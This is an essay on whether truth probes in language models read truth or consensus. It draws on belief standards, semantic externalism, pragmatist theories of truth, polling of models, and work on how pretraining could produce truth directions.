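*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that make an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees, and a feature that represents consensus would largely meet all four.

A feature is accurate if it gets claims right where researchers know the answer and expect the model to know it too. That limits the test to settled facts and excludes much of economics and philosophy. On settled facts, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, what the scientific community accepts is also what is true, so a feature that represents consensus passes too. They had earlier shown that such a coincidence can easily mislead. Azaria and Mitchell's probes scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40–60% once the data included negated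 sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Finding claims on which truth and consensus differ is harder than adding negations to a test set.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered judging a model's beliefs by whether they are reasonable given its training text instead of whether they are true. They chose truth because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed. The two standards conflict for the ulcer model, since rejecting the bacterial claim would be reasonable but wrong. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially selected text, and a library that stops in 1980 arguably qualifies.

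Coherence requires consistent answers across rephrasings and logical combinations. Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that satisfy it, but whether it does depends on how the feature represents opinion. Suppose one person accepts both P and Q, a second accepts only P and a third accepts only Q. Two thirds accept P, two thirds accept Q and one third accept "P and Q". If each person's views are consistent, these shares obey the laws of probability, so a feature that represents them is coherent. Representing only the majority's verdict would make the feature incoherent, because the majority accepts P and accepts Q but rejects "P and Q".

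Shares can also be incoherent where people have no opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Hardly anyone would accept that the number is even or that it is odd, but nearly everyone would accept that it is one or the other. The shares are then about 0, 0 and 1, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" must add up to 1. Checking for coherence can therefore reveal some consensus features, but not one that represents how people would guess if they had to choose.

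A feature is uniform if the same way of decoding it works across subjects. Researchers could then fit a probe on known facts and apply it where they don't know the answer. But people have opinions about cities, plants and numbers, so a consensus feature could be just as uniform as a truth feature, and a probe fitted to it would track opinion on the new subject too. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider weak evidence against strong uniformity.

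The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the feature as it would on a belief when it produces text. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. But nearly everyone agrees about umbrellas, so shifting a feature that represents consensus could have the same effect. A better task is one where success depends on a fact that the consensus gets wrong, such as having a model with only pre-1980 knowledge choose a treatment for an ulcer patient.

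Herrmann and Levinstein also expect a model to do better at any task when its beliefs become more accurate. Next-token prediction can be an exception. A model predicting the next sentence of a 1975 medical textbook will do better by relying on what the author believed causes ulcers than on what actually causes them.

"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" compares its conditions with three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, one of which is that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. The paper treats this criterion as redundant for beliefs, because any representation of truth can mark a claim wrongly. The criterion matters more when deciding whether a feature represents truth or consensus, because the answer determines what counts as a mistake. A high value for "Stress causes most peptic ulcers" in the pre-1980 model is a mistake if the feature represents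 truth, but not if it represents what doctors then believed.

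## How borrowed word meanings bear on what a model represents

Whether a sentence is mistaken depends on what its words mean, and speakers don't settle that alone. In the 1970s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that people often use words whose correct use only others can judge. If language models borrow meanings in the same way, their sentences are about trees and diseases, not just other text. But that wouldn't show that a truth direction inside the model tracks the facts about trees and diseases.

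### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Many people know that elms and beeches are trees that lose their leaves in winter, but can't tell them apart. Putnam (1975) said he was one of them. His ideas of the two trees were the same, yet his word "elm" referred to elms and "beech" to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) note in *Do Language Models Refer?* that if such a person points at an elm and calls it a beech, we take them to have said something false. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Only some speakers, such as botanists, need to know how to identify elms, and everyone else relies on them when using the word. Relying on others for what a word means is called semantic deference.

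In Burge's 1979 example, a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The patient accepts the correction, which suggests that he meant by "arthritis" what doctors mean, even while he was misusing the word. Burge then imagined a community whose doctors also use the word for certain pains in the thigh. The same patient, with the same body and history, could say the same sentence there and be right. Burge concluded that the patient would also have a different belief there, even though nothing inside him was different.

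People also defer to experts about facts. Suppose the doctor tells the patient that his wrist pain comes from a sprain, not arthritis. He will probably accept this too, but now he is relying on her to know the state of his wrist. If she has misread the scan, he has arthritis there even though they both deny it. She can't be wrong about the thigh in the same way, because medical usage determines that the word "arthritis" doesn't apply to thighs.

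The elm example works like the wrist example. Once botanists and the history of the word determine what "elm" means, "That tree is an elm" is true if the tree is an elm, even if nine out of ten passers-by would call it a beech.

### Whether a model's words refer

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of text can't learn what its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply with the case of Lucy, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would not be saying anything. But if Lucy repeats the sentence, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though she has never met Peano and couldn't tell him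 from any other logician.

Lucy differs from the ants because she belongs to a community that uses the name "Peano" to refer to Peano. A model trained on the sentence she read has learned a word with the same history, and Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's "Peano" probably refers to him too.

Saul Kripke's theory of names, which Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, also requires that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even a very slight intention of this kind. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states at all and argues that they don't need any. In his view, the intention matters only because it keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier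 ones, and training has the same effect because it makes a model use words as its training texts do. Koch extends the argument to words for natural kinds, such as "elm tree".

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history can't settle what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen had used another of Putnam's examples, an imagined planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks like water but has a different composition, XYZ. They argued that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ there because those are the liquids in each word's history. But every molecule of H₂O contains oxygen, so oxygen has been present whenever H₂O was. The history therefore doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every elm in the history of "elm" was likewise also a tree and a plant. Adding that people defer to chemists doesn't solve the problem. As Ostertag notes,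 chemists also use "water" for the far from pure liquid in a drinking glass, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment.

This problem concerns how anyone's words get their reference, and nobody concludes from it that "water" might mean oxygen. If something tied a model's use of a word to people's use of it, the model's word could inherit the same reference, however that reference is settled for people. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would prevent this if models can have the right intentions or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

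Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't have the intentions needed to give their words meaning. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her statement still seems false, so her intention must have helped to determine what "bat" meant. They argue that if a model produces the same sentence without any intention, nothing determines which kind of bat it is about. Readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it.

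Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim, as part of their evidence, that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. That is true only of the list a transformer starts from. In later layers, the activation for "bat" can differ between a story about cricket and one about caves. The activations can therefore contain information about which bat is meant, though this doesn't show that the model intends anything. Their stronger argument is that the same strings of text could have belonged to a language with quite different meanings. Training on them would have produced the same weights, so nothing inside the model fixes what the words mean. Koch could accept this, because he thinks the meaning comes from the people who wrote the text.

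Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, also thinks that models' words refer, but rejects Koch's reason. He doubts that models use words just as people do, since people can, for example, describe a red ball in front of them. His own argument uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain language, in keeping with its grammar. Green could perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka" with a feel for Swahili grammar but without knowing that it means "The dog barks". His words would still refer to dogs. Models are sensitive to grammar, so he concludes that they perform at least phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meanings. He takes no position on whether they also perform fuller speech acts, such as asserting something.

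An assertion commits the speaker to the truth of the sentence, whereas a phatic act does not. If Green is right, a model's output can refer to elms, and even be true, when the model has no view about them.

### Meaning without mental states

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, distinguishes how mental states come to have intentionality, the property of being about something, from how uttered words do. This debate often treats the two questions as one. Grindrod argues that a word can be about something even if none of its producer's mental states are, because the word belongs to a language that already has meanings.

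Grindrod models this on two theories. The first, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, describes a naming practice, in which a community associates a body of information with a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add to the information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans thought that speakers must intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops that requirement. The second theory is Ruth Millikan's, on which people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. A new use has meaning if it continues that history, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. Grindrod argues that a language model's output can continue that history, since training makes the model sensitive to how and when people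 have used each word.

Grindrod does not think that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are about the world. He argues that such a model would do just as well on text in an invented language whose words referred to nothing. This shows that a model can predict text well without links to the world, but a model trained on real text may still have them, because facts about elms helped to shape what people wrote about elms. Still, his position is consistent, and it allows a model's sentences to be about elms even if its activations are not. Evidence that a model's words refer is therefore not yet evidence that the activations a probe reads are about the world.

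### The elm sentence and three features

Suppose a park has three elms. A researcher gives a model a short text about each one, followed by the sentence "That tree is an elm", and records the value of a feature at the end of the sentence. Botanists and most visitors agree that the tree by the gate is an elm. The botanists also recognise the tree by the chapel, but most visitors call it a beech. Both groups think the tree by the pond is a beech, because the botanists relied on an old planting record without checking it and the visitors believe a sign copied from that record. But the text about this tree also includes a visitor's description of leaves with lopsided bases and toothed edges, which elms have and European beeches do not.

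| Tree | Feature that follows the trees | Feature that follows the botanists | Feature that follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the gate | High | High | High |
| By the chapel | High | High | Low |
| By the pond | High | Low | Low |

The word "elm" refers to elms throughout the table, and the sentence is true of all three trees, yet the three features still differ. Semantic deference fixes what the sentence claims, but a feature's value could indicate that the claim is true, that botanists accept it or that most people accept it. Similarly, if a pollster writes "10% yes" next to "That tree is an elm", the number is the share of respondents who said yes, even though the sentence is about the tree.

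As with the biopsy reports in the ulcer example, a high value for the tree by the pond could still come from a feature that tracks what the experts would say if they had read the same text.

Burge's conclusion about beliefs suggests that a model's beliefs, if it has any, may be about elms even if it could never pick one out, just as the patient's belief was about arthritis. But this doesn't settle what a feature represents either, because one must first show that the feature encodes the model's own beliefs and not a record of other people's.

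Mandelkern and Linzen's argument gives a reason not to infer what a model represents from what its words refer to. Lucy can refer to Peano because reference requires almost no knowledge, so her referring to him is no evidence that she knows anything about him. If a model's training text nearly always credited Peano with Gödel's proof, the model's words would still refer to Peano as well as Lucy's do, but a feature that followed the text would be high for the false sentence crediting him with the proof.

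Deference does affect which sentences make good tests. Suppose most people would accept "You can get arthritis in your thigh", which doctors would reject. The sentence may still fail to separate popular from expert consensus, because people who use "arthritis" loosely, for any lasting ache, may have no false belief about thighs. A feature with a high value could then be following the truth under the looser meaning. The tree by the chapel is a better test if the visitors mean by "elm" what botanists mean, because they are then wrong about the tree rather than just using the word differently.

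### From what a word means to what is the case

Mandelkern and Linzen keep the two kinds of deference separate, and so does Koch. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model may know nothing about logic and still refer to logicians. Koch gives the example of Martha, who has heard nothing about Barack Obama except the false claim that he was not born in the United States. She can talk about Obama, but the argument doesn't show that what she says about him is true.

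Grindrod reports an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that an internal state can be about the world only if the system has a function that involves the world. They suggest that training on human feedback could provide such a function. Users mark a chatbot's answers as true or false, and training makes answers marked "true" more likely, so this trains the model to align its output with the state of the world. Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a small part of training determined whether there was meaning at all, when models were already impressive without it.

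The argument has another gap. When a user marks an answer "true", the word means true, not "accepted by me", by the same reasoning as for "elm". But users, like the people who label the vault clips, can apply the word only to answers they believe are true, so training aligns the model with their judgements.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that something can have a function even if it sometimes makes errors. In a standard example, a frog's tongue has the function of catching flies, although frogs also snap at specks of dirt. Evolution favoured frogs that caught flies because swallowing dirt gave them no food. A model, however, gets the same reward for repeating a user's mistake as for stating a fact.

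## Whether truth differs from settled agreement

Calling a shared belief a mistake assumes that truth is more than agreement. Several philosophers have questioned that assumption. If they are right, a probe that detects some kind of consensus may be detecting truth, and it matters which kind of consensus it detects.

### Agreement now and agreement in the end

Most of these philosophers belong to pragmatism, an American tradition that began in the 1870s and explains a concept by the practical difference it makes. To explain truth, pragmatists ask what changes when someone calls a belief true. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), they share this method but hold different views of truth.

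Charles Sanders Peirce held that a true belief is one that would survive all further investigation. In 1878 he called truth "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains that he later relied less on fate and unanimity and described truth as the limit that scientific belief would approach if investigation never stopped. That limit is an ideal, so no poll can measure it. A belief held only out of stubbornness doesn't qualify as true, however many people hold it.

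William James linked truth to long-term usefulness. He also held that an idea becomes true when events verify it. On this view, truth depends on what happens when people act on a belief, and agreement matters only indirectly. An obvious objection is that some false beliefs are useful. For example, a patient who overestimates her chances of recovery may stick to her treatment better.

John Dewey came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility", which applies to a claim when a proper inquiry has ended in its favour. He counted cooking and engine repair as inquiry, along with science. This standard is stricter than assertability. The motivational speaker's claim about brains is assertable to a friendly audience, but no inquiry supports it. Dewey required that an inquiry had actually reached a result, and he regarded claims that nobody has yet tested as neither true nor false.

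Hilary Putnam wanted truth to be independent of what people can justify today. In 1981 he proposed that a claim is true if it would be rationally acceptable under ideal conditions, but moved away from this view in the 1990s. One problem was that nobody can specify the ideal conditions without either relying on the theory they already accept or claiming to see the world from outside every theory. A researcher who wanted to label test statements by ideal consensus would have the same problem, because the labels could only come from today's best theory.

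Richard Rorty came closest to equating truth with actual agreement. In 1979 he described truth as what our peers will, other things being equal, let us get away with saying, a phrase he later admitted was provocative. But he also recognised a cautionary use of "true", as in "That's justified, but it might not be true". Anyone who worries that a probe detects only consensus uses "true" in this way, so even Rorty's account leaves room for the worry.

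The table applies the five views to the claim "Bacteria cause most peptic ulcers" as it stood in 1975.

| View | Kind of agreement | Status of the claim in 1975 | What a probe that reads truth would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | Ideal | Already true | What investigators would settle on in the end |
| James | Actual, through use | Not yet true, because nobody had verified it | Which beliefs prove reliable when people act on them |
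| Dewey | Actual, through inquiry | Neither true nor false | Which claims have passed an inquiry, with a third score for untested ones |
| Putnam in 1981 | Ideal | Already true | What people would accept under ideal conditions |
| Rorty in 1979 | Actual | Not true, because doctors would have objected | What the relevant peers accept now |

If the model trained only on text from before 1980 has a feature that follows medical opinion, that feature is wrong about ulcers on Peirce's and Putnam's accounts, as it is on the ordinary view of truth. On Rorty's 1979 formula, the feature represents truth in 1975 and stops doing so once doctors accept the bacterial explanation, although neither the model nor the bacteria have changed.

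More recent pragmatists, such as Cheryl Misak and Huw Price, avoid defining truth by agreement. Price treats truth as a norm that makes people see a difference of opinion as something to resolve. This suggests another way to tell features apart. A model can represent both that the public accepts a claim and that neuroscientists reject it, without contradiction. A feature that played the role Price describes would have to represent the claim itself as true, false or unsettled.

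### Wright's argument from negation

Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), argued that truth and warranted assertibility can't belong to exactly the same claims. Take the claim that Shakespeare ate fish on his twentieth birthday. No known record bears on it, so nobody is entitled to assert it or to deny it. With P standing for the claim, the argument runs as follows:

1. "P" is true if and only if P.
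2. Likewise, "not-P" is true if and only if not-P.
3. By step 1, not-P holds if and only if "P" is not true.
4. By steps 2 and 3, "not-P" is true if and only if "P" is not true.
5. If truth were the same as assertibility, "not-P" would therefore be assertible whenever "P" was not.
6. When the evidence is neutral, neither "P" nor "not-P" is assertible, so truth and assertibility are different properties.

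Wright accepted that someone trying to assert only true claims will do the same things as someone trying to assert only justified ones.

Dewey could avoid this conclusion by rejecting step 1 for untested claims. But he would then have to accept that Shakespeare may have eaten fish that day even though the claim "Shakespeare ate fish that day" is not true.

A better reply for a follower of Peirce is that Wright's argument compares truth with what people can assert now. If inquiry eventually settled every question, the evidence would no longer be neutral. "Not-P" would then be assertible exactly when "P" was not, and step 4 would hold for ideal agreement too. Wright himself developed a notion of this kind, calling a claim superassertible if some justification for it would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought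 this notion as well suited to a pragmatist account of truth as any other, though he doesn't call himself a pragmatist.

This reply assumes that inquiry would settle every question. In 1878 Peirce was confident that it would, at least for questions that people can investigate. But every trace of Shakespeare's meals may be gone, in which case no amount of investigation would reveal what he ate. Misak asks only whether a belief would withstand doubt if we inquired as far as we fruitfully could, but it is still unclear what to say when no inquiry would be fruitful. The reply is convincing for ulcers, because doctors could always have examined more stomachs, but much weaker for past events that left no trace.

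Wright's argument is also why claims with no evidence either way, like the one about the number of stars in the Milky Way, are useful for checking probes. A feature that represents assertability should have a low value for both the claim and its negation, whereas probabilities of truth should add up to about 1. The check doesn't help with probes whose training rewards scores that add up to 1. It also can't separate truth from ideal agreement if, as Peirce hoped, inquiry would settle every question.

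### Whether language models take part in inquiry

If truth is what inquirers would eventually agree on, it matters whether a language model is an inquirer. Legg argues in *Peirce and Generative AI* that it is not. She starts from Peirce's three kinds of sign. A symbol, such as the word "city", stands for its object by convention. An index, such as a pointing finger or the glow of a distant fire, has a direct connection to its object. An icon, such as a map, shares its object's structure.

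Inquiry needs indices, icons and symbols. In Legg's example, someone finds a new pink beetle and names it. At first the name is an index, tied to the insect in front of the finder. Descriptions of its colour and habits are icons. As other people find more specimens and correct the descriptions, these signs become general symbols that apply to the whole species.

Legg argues that language models have captured how words go together, which is one aspect of symbols, but lack indices, which would tie their output to particular objects. She argues that they also lack icons, which for her include logical form. As evidence, she cites a conversation in which ChatGPT stated that Romeo kills himself and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. She also cites a test of propositional logic on which ChatGPT scored 48% and GPT-4 scored 64%. Those are early models, so the scores are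 weak evidence about current ones, but her point about indices doesn't depend on the scores.

Legg, like Peirce, treats truth as a limit that a community of inquirers approaches but can never confirm it has reached. Language models "as currently implemented" don't have the right relations to the world to belong to that community. If so, their agreement with a claim wouldn't bring it any closer to being settled.

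A probe could still be informative, because a feature can indicate what inquirers have found without being an inquirer, just as tree rings indicate a tree's age. Legg's account makes it harder to see how a feature could be right about questions no inquirer has investigated. Recorded measurements, such as the biopsy reports in the ulcer example, are a partial exception.

### Polling language models

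In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement among language models is a guide to truth. They gave five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion weights, questions with two possible answers. There were 100 questions each on general facts, common sense and events after the models' training data ended, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. The researchers then applied five rules for choosing a final answer, both to each model's 25 answers and to the pool of 125 from all five models. The simplest was a majority vote, and others gave more weight to confident answers.

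No rule was consistently better than taking a single answer. On the factual questions, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 80.1% with single answers and scored 80.0% by majority vote. On the expert questions, the figures were 11.7% and 8.7%. Voting raised the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% on the factual questions, but with only 100 questions, the margin of error was about eight points either way. On questions about future events, every rule did about as well as chance.

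The scores on the expert questions are far below the 50% that tossing a coin would give, partly because the exam's creators accepted a question only after several leading models had failed it. The questions therefore show that models can agree on a wrong answer, but not how often they do so on ordinary questions.

One of the rules, Surprisingly Popular, was designed for cases where the majority is wrong. It picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that it is Harrisburg and expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but it gets only 80% of the vote, so the rule picks Harrisburg. This works only if a minority knows the answer and foresees the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that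 language models rarely form such a minority. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer gave 80% accuracy. That figure needs confirming, because an appendix to the same paper reports large gains from the rule on these questions.

Voting improves accuracy when voters make different mistakes, but these models often made the same ones. Of the problems in a mathematics benchmark that several models got wrong, 53% were ones where they gave the same wrong answer. Shared knowledge can't fully explain this agreement, because the models' choices were correlated, by up to 0.35, even when the prompt was a random string of characters followed by a request to pick A, B, C or D.

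The researchers also asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes. The predictions were close to the actual votes, but a model's confidence in its answer was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models predict collective opinion much better than they predict correctness. The comparison is uneven, however, because a model can predict the votes of similar models by assuming that they will answer as it does, which doesn't help it judge whether the answer is right. The experiment also polled language models rather than people and examined only their answers, not their activations, so it is not evidence that models have a separate feature for human consensus.

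The result bears mainly on theories of truth that appeal to actual agreement. It would be a serious problem for anyone who identified truth with whatever a group of language models agrees on. Rorty could reply that the models are not the relevant peers. The answer keys record what people had agreed on, except for the forecasts, which events settled, so he could describe the models' errors as a disagreement between the models and those people. Peirce, Dewey and Putnam would not count the vote as inquiry, because 125 answers add no new observations. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues similarly expect truthfulness to improve when systems get outside information, such as by looking things up or running code.

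### Whether models represent propositions

A proposition is what a sentence claims, and it can be true or false. In the preprint *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha argues that current models lack an adequate representation of propositions because they represent meaning at the level of tokens, and a token on its own is neither true nor false. On this account, models invent facts because they combine words that usually go together, and nothing inside them marks the result as false.

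In one experiment he cites as evidence, researchers corrected a model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek". The model was then less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. A system that stored each fact separately should not have this problem.

If models had no propositions at all, probes could not detect consensus either, since people accept or reject claims rather than single words. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that probes detect consensus rather than truth. Mácha also grants that researchers have found directions related to truth, and that models do represent simple propositions, each spread over many vectors. The remaining objection is about how models store facts. The Namibia experiment supports this objection by showing that facts are entangled, but the model still represents them.

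Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons count against the stronger claim. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" contain the same words, but only the second is true. A probe that distinguishes such sentences must use information about how the words combine.

Mácha would prefer to give each simple proposition its own vector, so that changing one would not change the others. But if each vector has 4,096 entries, at most 4,096 vectors can be linearly independent, far fewer than the number of simple facts.

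### A sentence that every probe gets wrong

In *Truth is not a direction*, a blog post published on 10 July 2026, Jansma argues that even a model that represented propositions perfectly could not have a perfect truth probe. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out all and only the true sentences of arithmetic.

Jansma's example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." Suppose the probe gives it 0.3, which counts as false. Then the sentence is true, and the probe has labeled it false. If the probe gives it 0.8, which counts as true, the sentence is false, and the probe has labeled it true. The same argument works for any probe, linear or not, as long as the language can describe the probe and its scores.

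He tried this on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a probe trained on 120 labelled sentences. The probe got 94% of 36 new sentences right, but its scores for sentences like the one above seemed to follow no pattern. The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the cause.

Degrees of truth between 0 and 1 help with only some paradoxical sentences. "This sentence is not true" can consistently score ½, because ½ solves x = 1 − x. "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, it is true and should score 1, and otherwise it is false and should score 0.

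*Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) argues that Tarski's reasoning shows we can't assume that every meaningful sentence has a definite truth value. "This sentence is not true" may therefore be neither true nor false. But the sentence in Jansma's first example is either true or false. The probe is a program that outputs a number, so anyone can read the number and see whether the sentence is true. The probe has made an error that a second probe could avoid.

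The error is also confined to an unusual kind of sentence. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) notes that truth can be defined for restricted classes of arithmetic sentences, though not for all arithmetic sentences at once. Similarly, Jansma's argument allows a probe to be right about every sentence on ulcers or elms, and he expects truth probes to be useful. The argument also doesn't favour the view that probes detect consensus. Everyone who looked up the score would agree on whether his sentence was true, so a probe meant to detect agreement among informed people would get it wrong too.

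## What learning to predict text gives a model reason to represent

Pretraining rewards a model for accurate prediction, not for truth as such, whichever account of truth is right. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5, 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. Training therefore favors a feature that represents truth only if the feature lowers this loss. Researchers have offered several arguments that it does, but most of them apply equally well to a feature that represents consensus.

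### How one false claim helps to predict the next

A web page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat. A model that represented the first claim as false could assign a higher probability to the second. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, and they used their toy model to calculate how much a truth feature would improve prediction.

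Each training example in their data has four parts: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability ρ both attributes are the right ones, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge on the second attribute. A model that checks the first pair knows whether to expect the right attribute or a random one. When there are very many possible attributes, the check lowers the average loss on the second one by

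H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit if half the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even the smaller benefit was enough to produce a truth direction. With 512 subjects and 99% correct examples, a one-layer transformer memorised the right attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, and at that stage it predicted the right attribute even after a wrong first pair. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate correct examples from corrupted ones. Around the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the memorised attribute when the first pair was wrong.

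A simplified version of the model shows how this can work. The model adds the attribute it has memorised for the subject to the activation, then subtracts the attribute that appears in the text. If the two match, they cancel, leaving an activation with a smaller magnitude. The next step rescales every activation to the same magnitude, which amplifies what remains, including the prediction for the second subject. The model is therefore more confident in that prediction after a correct pair.

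This mechanism compares the text with the attribute the model has memorised, which is the most frequent one in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in the toy model as agreement with that attribute. If most of the training text paired ulcers with stress, the mechanism would mark "stress" as true. The experiment shows how a feature for agreement with most of the training text can arise, but it gives no reason to expect that feature to mark a common error as false.

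To see whether false claims cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled events by whether they happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But because the labels apply to events, a true sentence such as "The bomb did not explode" can contain an event labelled false. The clustering is therefore only indirect evidence that false statements occur together.

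They also tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about which languages people speak. The model gave the correct answer in the next sentence about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that only continued the pattern of mismatched names and languages would do the same.

Larger models also go through the toy model's two stages during training, but less neatly. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how often saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, completed facts correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true. The last column gives the chance that the probe scores a true context above a false one.

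| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe result (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorisation and the truth signal rose together for most of training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that rescaling created the signal in Pythia, where it built up gradually over many layers. Large models probably develop a truth direction in one or more other ways.

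### Questions that no person can answer

A more ambitious version of the co-occurrence argument concerns a future model that could answer questions no human can. Suppose it is given a list of such questions, each followed by the right answer. It should continue the list with another right answer, and to do this it would have to represent that the earlier answers were correct. A feature for what people would accept would not help, because people have no view on these questions.

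A model given a list of superhuman answers may not have learned to continue it correctly, because its training text contains very few such answers and training has hardly ever rewarded it for doing so. In text that people wrote, what an expert would accept predicts the next answer at least as well as what is correct. If the answers on the list contradicted expert opinion, the model might continue as if a crank had written them.

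However, knowledge that nobody had when a text was written can sometimes help predict it. People's opinions don't determine the next reading in a weather log or the output of a computer program. A model that represents how weather or programs behave will predict these records better than one that represents only what people think about them. But a model could predict temperatures very well without connecting that knowledge to the sentence "It was colder on Tuesday than on Monday", and a truth probe depends on that connection.

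### Reliable sources as a group

No source is right about everything. A health agency may be reliable on vaccines and an encyclopedia on geography, so a model needs some way to connect them to have a general notion of truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that such sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group them into a "truthful persona" and use it to predict what any member of the group would write on a new subject. They defined truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, so their hypothesis is about expert consensus.

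Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, an early open assistant model, on TruthfulQA's misconception questions. They trained a linear probe on activations from the question alone to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 65%, above random guessing. Alpaca had therefore computed something relevant to the truthfulness of its answer before it began to answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this was probably the question's style or a false assumption in it.

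They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. But many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so the right answer is often "no", and a model can learn to answer "no" without any notion of truth. On a separate set of misconceptions, human raters found a much smaller rise, from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

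To control the training data, Joshi and colleagues also created an artificial arithmetic dataset in which every operator had a "true" and a "false" meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Each equation began with the name of the agent that produced it. In one version, agents A and B used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while C and D used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no group was truthful overall.

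Probes fitted on half the operators predicted truthfulness on the other half better when the data included the truthful group. In a related test, agent G was truthful about three operators, and the data had no examples of it using a fourth. The model predicted that G would be truthful about the fourth operator too when the data included a truthful group. Otherwise, it predicted that G would answer like the agent most similar to it, which was untruthful about that operator.

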